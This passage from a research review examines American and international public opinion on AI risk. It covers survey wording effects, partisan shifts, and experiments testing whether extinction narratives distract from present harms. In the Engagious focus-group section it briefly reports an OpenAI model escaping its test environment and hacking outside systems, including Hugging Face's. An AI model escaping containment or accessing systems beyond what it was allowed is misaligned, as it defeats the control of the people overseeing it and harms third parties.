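| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% positive |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

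All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the options. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good, and 55% chose harm while about a third chose good. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% took. Its negative share was nearly the same, at 52%, but only 9% chose the positive answer. The surveys also differed in other ways. Quinnipiac asked about consequences and Pew about feelings, and Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, the results would imply that about 25 of every 28 people who lost the middle option moved to the positive side. To isolate the effect of the options, a pollster would have to give each set to a random half of one sample.

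Adding another answer option also lowers the negative share. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, and included "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" among the possible answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% said negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both, while 13% were unsure. Depending on the answers offered, a headline writer could truthfully report that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, or that most do not expect its effect to be negative overall.

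In 2023, changing the question even changed whether positive or negative views of AI were more common. That summer, 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited. The same year, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 48% said good while 31% said harm (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023). Differences between the samples may explain part of the contrast, but the answers are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited, as many people do before an operation.

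Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society but only 31% expected one on themselves. Other researchers have found wider gaps using other scales. People may simply be more optimistic about their own lives, but the gap could also arise because many of them learn about AI's dangers from reports about other people.

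The middle option in Pew's question matters for studying single narratives because it let people report two reactions at once, and 37% said they felt equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's question had no such option, so its results may make the public look more divided into camps than it is.

### Whether worries compete

To test whether one worry excludes others, researchers need people to rate several dangers separately. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes one such study, which the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. It recruited 403 Americans online and showed them 16 possible dangers, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The dangers included low-quality AI content, job losses, scams, biased decisions, armed drones and superintelligence.

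All 120 correlations between pairs of worries were positive, with an average of 0.48. People who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about jobs, scams and bias. If worrying about one risk made people worry less about the others, at least some of these correlations should have been negative. Travis M. also reports that a single factor, general concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. This is largely the same finding, because an average correlation of 0.48 among 16 ratings implies that the main factor's share is about (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%.

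The list contained no dangers unrelated to AI, so the study can't separate worry about AI from general anxiety or a habit of picking high numbers. If such a habit pushed all of a person's ratings up or down together, it could hide a real trade-off, in which the ratings would otherwise be negatively correlated on average, only by accounting for more than 48% of the variation in each rating. That seems like a lot for the habit alone, though perhaps less so if anxiety adds to it. The sample was also small and opt-in, but only an odd kind of bias in who joined would turn 120 negative relationships into positive ones.

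A correlation of 0.48 means that one rating accounts for only about 23% of the variation in another, so two equally worried people may be concerned about quite different dangers. Respondents were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Average concern was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every danger except the suffering of AI systems. This suggests that people differ in how much they worry overall and in which dangers worry them most, but that few have only one worry.

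Many people also hold hopes and worries about AI at the same time. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults separately about risks and benefits from October 7 to 16, 2025. They call this online sample nationally representative, which usually means that its makeup matches the population's, not necessarily that people were selected at random. For society as a whole, 85.6% thought AI was at least somewhat risky and 75.0% thought it was at least somewhat beneficial. Because these figures add up to 160.6%, at least 60.6% of respondents must have said both. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter agreed both that AI would cross lines that nobody should cross (59.4%) and that it would help humanity push beyond its current limits (65.9%).

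Conviction Narrative Theory predicted that worries about AI would rise and fall together, and they do. It also predicted that people who believe in the dangers would reject the story of abundance. The Wisconsin figures show that most people don't reject it completely, but they don't show whether people who see more risk tend to see less benefit, which would require correlating each person's two answers. The September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs.

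The October 2026 Pew survey is a rough real-world test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Pew interviewed people about a month after Coxon's warning had made extinction a national topic. Worry about schools and the environment had risen sharply since earlier surveys, whereas it should have fallen if the claim were right. The public as a whole did not swap one concern for the other, though the totals can't show whether the people who heard most about extinction were the ones who grew more worried about schools. Part of the increase may also have come before September.

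### Worries that people raise themselves

In these surveys, people respond to dangers that the pollster names. Someone can agree in a second that a danger is worrying without having thought about it before or ever thinking about it again. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but not all of them have necessarily adopted the extinction narrative.

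In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,407 adults, 58% supported the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but about 68% said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI's possible negative effects. Respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction this century had a median of 15% and an average of 26%, though the most common estimate was around 1%. Evidently, many people who gave one of the higher estimates did not worry much about AI day to day.

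Asking people to name one danger makes AI look even less important. In Rethink Priorities' other large poll, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. But 22% of the same sample thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, so most of those people must have named something else as the most likely cause. Readers who saw only the 4% would badly underestimate how many people took the possibility seriously in 2023. The 58% alone would lead them to overestimate how much people thought about it.

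Among people in the Rethink Priorities survey who disagreed with the extinction statement, 36% thought that other problems mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. The statement compared AI only to pandemics and nuclear war, so these people brought up climate change themselves. AI may therefore compete for attention with other public problems, even if different AI risks don't compete with one another. A pollster could measure this by asking people what worries them about the future, without mentioning AI, and recording how often AI comes up and which danger they describe. Even the question about daily worry mentioned AI, so it probably overstates how often people think about it.

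### The parties change places

The second test for a single narrative is organisation, which requires a person's answers to separate questions to fit together. The general level of concern in the Clearer Thinking study meets a weak version of this test, since a person who rates one danger highly will probably rate another highly too. But a narrative should also affect which dangers people fear most. Someone who believes AI is overhyped should fear bad automated decisions more than superintelligence, and the positive correlation between such worries does not show this division.

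People's overall mood about AI also doesn't determine their views of particular uses. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that the Pew sample in which 52% were more concerned than excited was divided on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health. About half expected it to damage the relationship between patients and doctors, while about three in ten thought it could improve access to care. People's own experience with AI also seems to be separate from their overall mood. In February 2026, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, although adults with negative expectations for society outnumbered those with positive ones by more than two to one.

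Politics could also organise opinion about AI, through *partisan sorting*, the process by which supporters of different parties come to hold different views on an issue. The evidence for this has changed quickly. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Roser cites this last comparison, which Pew published in September 2026, but the interviews took place in June, before the September alarm.

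The national total doesn't show this reversal, because the changes in the two parties cancelled out and overall concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. If the two parties had about the same number of supporters in 2023, a 15-point gap means that roughly 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats were concerned then. Republican concern has since fallen by about 10 points, and Democratic concern has risen by about 11.

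Fear of extinction, by contrast, has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity, by 45% to 42%. In 2026 liberals were more likely to worry, by 61% to 44%. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and liberals are not the same group as Democrats, so its results aren't exactly comparable with Pew's. But a 19-point rise among liberals is hard to dismiss as noise.

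Knowing a person's politics still helps little in predicting whether they worry about AI. If a Democrat or a Republican were chosen with equal chance, guessing that the person is more concerned than excited would be right 52.5% of the time on the June 2026 figures. Guessing that Democrats are more concerned than excited and Republicans are not would be right 53.5% of the time. On YouGov's question about the end of humanity, knowing whether someone is liberal or conservative would not have improved the guess in 2023, but by 2026 it raised the success rate from 52.5% to 58.5%. Answers about extinction have begun to divide by ideology, though many liberals are unconcerned and many conservatives are worried.

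### Party cues, distrust and older disputes

Partisan sorting can happen because people copy their side's politicians, which political scientists call following party cues. Senator Sanders's support for Coxon's warning could move liberals in this way, although Pew's reversal came before it. People may also judge AI by how far they trust whoever controls it. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, after the surveys in which Republicans were more worried and before those in which Democrats were. Gottfried and colleagues found that trust moved in the same direction. Their figures show the percentage of each party's supporters who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

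| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2024 | 70 | 54 |
| The government | 2026 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies | 2024 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies | 2026 | 53 | 65 |

Distrust fits the government figures well because each party had less confidence in the regulator when the other held the White House. It fits the company figures only if people also came to associate AI companies with the new administration. It doesn't fit the conservatives YouGov surveyed, because if distrust drove their fear of extinction, that fear should have fallen once a president they trusted took office. The two trends could also have a common cause, or some people may have become worried about AI first and then lost confidence in its overseers.

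Some of the shift may have little to do with politics. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority had been. Young Americans lean Democratic, so growing concern among them would raise Democratic concern even if nobody paid attention to party leaders. Comparing young Democrats with young Republicans would show how much of the party gap remains once age is accounted for.

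When researchers ask about separate risks, political differences appear on only some of them. In the Clearer Thinking study, political views did not predict overall concern, and conservatives were slightly less worried about only two of the 16 dangers, inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from late September 2026 in which the parties gave similar priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers but disagreed about environmental harm and competition with other countries. American parties argued about inequality, discrimination and the environment long before chatbots existed. People seem to apply those positions when an AI question touches on the same dispute, roughly as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict.

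That theory has more trouble with the earlier figures. People who favor free enterprise should have been the less worried group from the beginning, yet in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were the more worried one. Kahan could reply that AI had not yet acquired a political meaning. Wisconsin's survey supports the view that any such meaning is recent. In October 2025, between 84% and 87% of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society, and its detailed tables put the share who saw at least some benefit between 74% and 76% in each group. (The report's summary gives 84.2% for Republicans on benefits, but its table adds up to 75.6%.)

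The three explanations lead to different predictions. If distrust of the president drives concern, a Democratic president should make Republicans the more worried party again. If people take cues from party leaders, their views should change when the leaders' positions do, whoever is president, and those who follow politics most closely should change first. If older disputes are responsible, the parties should keep disagreeing about AI's effects on inequality and the environment through several changes of government, and the gap on other dangers should stay small. Distrust currently best explains the reversal in Pew's series, mainly because of when the reversal happened. But this evidence comes from only one change of president, and much else happened in AI in the same years.

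### Outside the United States

In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a higher share than in many of the 24 other countries that Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) compare in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. A later Pew survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

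So people in many countries expect AI to eliminate jobs, including people with no stake in American party politics. The mixture of excitement and pessimism suggests that Americans aren't unusual in having both hopes and fears about AI. Comparing countries is risky, because "concerned" may be a stronger word in one language than in another, and people use AI for different things in different places. But other countries would be useful for testing the distrust explanation. If it is right, then where a government has recently changed hands, supporters of the losing party should have become more worried about AI than supporters of the winning one.

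### Whether the same people stay worried

These surveys give little evidence about whether the same people stay concerned over time, because they report only totals. In Pew's series, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, so the share who were more concerned than excited both times could be anything from 2% to 50%.

The reversal between the parties narrows this range slightly. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by about 10 points among Republicans and rose by about 11 among Democrats, so at least about one adult in ten must have changed their answer, unless enough people changed parties instead. The true number is probably much higher, since changes in opposite directions within a party cancel out.

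Pew could track how individuals' views change, because members of its panel answer many surveys over the years. Matching each member's answers from 2023, 2024 and later would show how many stayed concerned and whether former worriers became excited or only moved to the middle. It would not show their reasons. Someone could worry about deepfakes in 2023 and extinction in 2026 and give the same answer both times.

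## Experiments that give people a story and measure what changes

Randomised experiments can show whether a particular story changed anyone's view of AI, which even a long panel study would not. Several bear on the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

### The distraction argument

The complaint became common in 2023, after a series of public warnings about extinction. In a Scientific American essay titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", Hanna and Bender argued that policy should rest on sound research, and that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics who take the industry's money. Nature ran an editorial with a similar message. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

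The complaint can be that individuals who read about rogue superintelligence will care less about biased hiring software, or that institutions such as governments, funders and newsrooms will spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the institutional argument. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. The paper objects that the release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the fear. It adds that more investment need not reduce attention to present harms, and that companies worry a good deal about harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

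Government actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction headlines shape policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of such headlines and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The international AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later concentrated on catastrophic risks. Nobody knows what either would have covered without the headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effects on agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. Researchers can't easily randomise what governments hear, so almost all the experimental evidence is about individuals.

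### Extinction headlines and present harms

The main test is by Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ.

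Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

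| What participants rated | Month and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, extinction-type risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
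| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes for present harms are positive, whereas all seven should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. Most of the six are small enough to be chance. The only clear effect on present harms is the rise in February, when people who had just read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing such harm.

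The fall of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence for distraction in the study, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in June, but the June estimate is imprecise. Its unadjusted p-value implies that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Roughly averaging the two months gives a fall of a little under 0.2 points in the perceived impact of present harms and a rise of about the same size in their perceived likelihood. Neither average is clearly different from zero. So if extinction headlines make present harms look slightly less serious, they may also make them look slightly more likely.

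The impact question may also be unreliable. Even when supposing that both happened, participants on average rated extinction-type risks about as significant as present harms. Anyone who took the question literally should have rated the end of humanity higher. Some people were probably rating how much the subject mattered to them today. Others may have compared present harms with the extinction headlines, and so given a biased loan decision a lower number without caring any less about it.

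Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. Hoes summed this up online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes extinction seriously, called the phrase obnoxious but accepted the result, and noted that any bias the phrase revealed ran against the finding. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An experiment in which people read five headlines once can't support a much stronger claim. The distraction argument is also mostly about attention, which is limited in a way that ratings aren't, since people can rate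 two dangers 9 each but can't read two articles at the same time.

### When one worry spreads to others

An experiment on a different danger suggests that worry about AI spreads. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. Some read that AI saves energy, for instance by running buildings more efficiently, and others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. The texts came from either a scientist or a journalist, and the source made almost no difference.

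On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group, who read nothing, averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29, leaving the two groups of readers about 50 points apart, a quarter of the scale. Opinions that a few paragraphs can move this far can't have been very firm. Both groups of readers also rated themselves as *less* well informed about the subject than the control group did.

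The negative text changed other opinions too. It lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, about a third of its effect on the environmental question, and made them less inclined to use AI in future. It also seemed to worsen their view of AI's effect on their own life and work, but those results disappear when the analysis leaves out background characteristics. The positive text had no wider effect on beliefs. Brodeur and his colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the positive text was mostly about efficient buildings while the negative one was about AI in general. Even so, a story about electricity made people more pessimistic about what AI would do for humanity, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument would predict.

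In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common criticism that human-sounding language about AI misleads the public. They gave people seven or eight pages of neutral articles. Some versions described how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", while others avoided such words. Of 13 outcomes, 12 showed evidence of little or no difference between the versions and one was inconclusive.

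To check that a single reading could change anyone's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, which they labeled "Doomsday". Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. For the effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. For safety testing the ratio was 37, but some of that change may come from the questions, which were different before and after the reading and always came in the same order.

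The packet did not change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers. The result was inconclusive on loss of human control, the subject closest to the extinction narrative. People apparently came to think worse of AI in general without clearly adopting the story they had read. The evidence is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

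### Making people choose a message

None of this shows which story a campaigner should use. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise against using the extinction story. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and they write openly as advocates who think the risk of extinction is real and want the public to demand regulation.

An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, although they came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

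This method ranks the themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all six would move people to protest. The result can show that people preferred other messages to those about extinction, but not that extinction messages fail or that anyone's beliefs changed. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale.

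Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The message test doesn't check any of these explanations. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case because it was about mass death and still helped to mobilize the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the danger did not feel abstract, because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. They may be right, and if so, a vivid enough accident could make the danger from AI feel less abstract too.

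The weakest part of their strategy is getting from worry about jobs to support for rules against catastrophe. People in their own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Voters who do want political action on jobs may ask for retraining or benefits, which would do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control.

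### Arguments and counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four rounds of polling by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In all, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

In the opening round, each argument for extinction risk came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk and only 7 raised them, a split that chance would rarely produce. The main round, with 500 people, left out the counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If exactly 500 people answered, 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance would produce a gap that large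 about one time in seventeen. So the arguments had little effect on their own, and a few lines of rebuttal may have been enough to reverse it.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it did little to raise their estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising them. One reader suggested that this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which pulled higher estimates down towards 5%. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". The dummy argument's high rating is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks people how convincing they found an argument.

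Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, a reading that took about three minutes and asked how it had affected their concern about AI. He reports that 79% said they were more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave a number before and after reading, only a fifth gave a higher number afterwards. The two studies used different readings, but they also asked different questions, and Wilson's came close to leading people to say that the text had worked.

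The kind of story probably makes some difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI risks raised concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This fits the theory that absorbing stories persuade people.

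### Live audiences

Studies in which people spend an hour with a story find larger shifts, but their designs are weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, was discussing the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

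About 180 people came, and 89 answered the surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unhindered, rose from 50% to 70%. The median could only move in jumps because people chose from seven ranges. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

The shift depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People hearing the case for the first time may have had more to learn, had fewer objections ready, or felt more pressure to agree in a room full of people who did.

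The event had no control group. Its audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The median estimate in the AI Impacts poll was 11%, so most Americans would start with very different views. The event shows how a book's author can influence people who chose to come and hear him.

Campaigners have also tried combining several stories in one script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an AI system that had misbehaved and then to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

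In July, the script supported its section on catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. The warnings persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. By August, Engagious had replaced them with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that people who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now took it seriously, and that many were horrified.

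This finding is worth following up, but the evidence for it is poor. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. It calls the optimistic script the "opposition", which makes clear which side the research was meant to help. An experiment could check the finding cheaply by randomly giving half of a large sample the executives' warnings and the other half the incident. Still, the script probably wouldn't have worked if hearing about lost jobs had made people unwilling to hear about catastrophe, or the reverse.

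### Two months later

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the only experiment on AI narratives here that followed up with participants after the day they took part. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024 and showed most of them an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced version combined the two.

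The pessimistic statement raised the share of respondents who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1. The optimistic statement lowered these shares by 2.6 and 2.9 points. About two months later the researchers reinterviewed 2,991 people, and the groups no longer differed.

They conclude that the effect did not persist, but the follow-up could have missed a weaker effect. If all groups returned at similar rates, the margin of error for comparing the pessimistic group with the control group was about five points. The follow-up would probably have detected a 6.7-point effect, but could easily have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, which happened between the experiment and the follow-up, may also have hidden any remaining effect.

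Battiston and colleagues also checked what people did. Around 43% said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. Most of the other studies rely on what people say they think or would do, which may not match how they act.

| Study | Who took part | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 on Prolific, US and UK | Random groups, control read nothing | Extinction seems more possible, no consistent fall for present harms | None |
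| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 Americans | Random groups, control read nothing | Large on the environment, smaller on humanity | None |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 on Prolific, 97 with the Doomsday packet | Random wording, but Doomsday readers only before and after | Wording hardly matters, catastrophe reading lowers view of AI | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 in three countries | Random groups, control read nothing | 6.7 points more want intervention after pessimistic text | No difference after two months |
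| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Before and after, with a dummy argument | Estimates up 1.3 points | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Forced choice between messages | Jobs first, extinction last | None |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 at a book talk | Before and after | Average estimate up 6 points | None |
| Engagious | Focus groups of unstated size | Two versions of a script | Real incident more persuasive than warnings | None |

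None of these studies used a probability sample, although some matched their participants to the population on characteristics such as age and sex. Many made people pay unusually close attention. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who failed a reading test, and Battiston and colleagues didn't let people continue until they had answered every question about the statement correctly. People who glance at the same headline on a phone would probably react less.

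### Whether a new story replaces the old one

In these experiments, a story about one danger did not reduce concern about others, which is what Conviction Narrative Theory predicts. Headlines about extinction left concern about present harms roughly unchanged or raised it slightly, a text about energy use lowered hopes for humanity, and a packet about catastrophe had no visible effect on views about jobs.

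In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic statement prompted mentions of job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic. Of those willing to sign a petition, more chose the balanced one after reading the optimistic or the balanced statement. So a hopeful story can weaken a frightening one, but the usual result seems to be a more mixed opinion rather than a single new story.

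A small average change could come from a few people changing their minds completely. If 2% of people raised their estimate from 10% to 75% and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by 1.3 points, as it did in the AI Impacts poll. But the published figures show that, both in that poll and at Harvard, at least six in ten people did not change their estimate.

### One reading and years of them

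One objection is that people form their views of AI over years of hearing these stories, not from five headlines. Feeds and chatbots can repeat the stories daily, so an effect too small to detect after one reading might build up.

How much the effect could build up depends on how fast it fades. Suppose someone reads an extinction story every week, each story lowers their concern about present harms by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives to the following week. The total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). The June experiment by Hoes and Gilardi can't exclude a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. With a fall that size, the total would level off at 0.4 points if half the effect survives each week, which hardly matters, but at 2 points if 90% survives, which would matter a great deal. Even at 90%, only about 40% of a single reading's effect would remain after nine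 weeks, and a follow-up like the one by Battiston and colleagues might well miss it.

The objection is partly right, because the short experiments do not rule out a slow distraction effect. But the June data are equally consistent with a rise of 0.4 points per reading, which would build up to 4 points, and most of the estimates are in that direction.

The Clearer Thinking survey helps here because its participants had lived through more than two years of extinction warnings, and those who worried about one AI risk still tended to worry about others. But layoffs, reports of children harmed by chatbots, and other events may have raised concern about present harms enough to hide any distraction caused by the warnings. A direct test would send a random half of a panel an extinction story every week for several months and record which articles about AI each half then chose to read.

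## What the experts disagree about

Several of the messages in these experiments relied on the authority of experts, and the experts disagree. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

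A p(doom) combines at least two judgments, about whether someone will build AI far more capable than people and whether that AI will then escape control and ruin humanity. A researcher who gives the first an 80% chance and the second 10% multiplies them to get 8%, as does a researcher who gives the first 10% and the second 80%. A better method of control would reassure the researcher who expects such AI, while a leap in capabilities would alarm the one who doesn't. Experts also disagree about how quickly society will absorb AI and which harms deserve priority, and a p(doom) shows little about either.

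### The 2023 survey of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey of expert opinion. It questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023 and is now three years old, but the results can look newer because a journal published them in October 2025. Respondents imagined machines that outperform people at every task, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the average was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

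About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or roughly a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress over the next five years, with 35% preferring slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed.

Small changes in wording affected respondents' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked one random group about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more. They asked another group about the same outcome arising from an inability to control AI, and 51% put the chance that high. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second group should have given lower estimates. Many respondents were probably expressing a general level of worry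 rather than calculating a probability.

### How fast capabilities will grow

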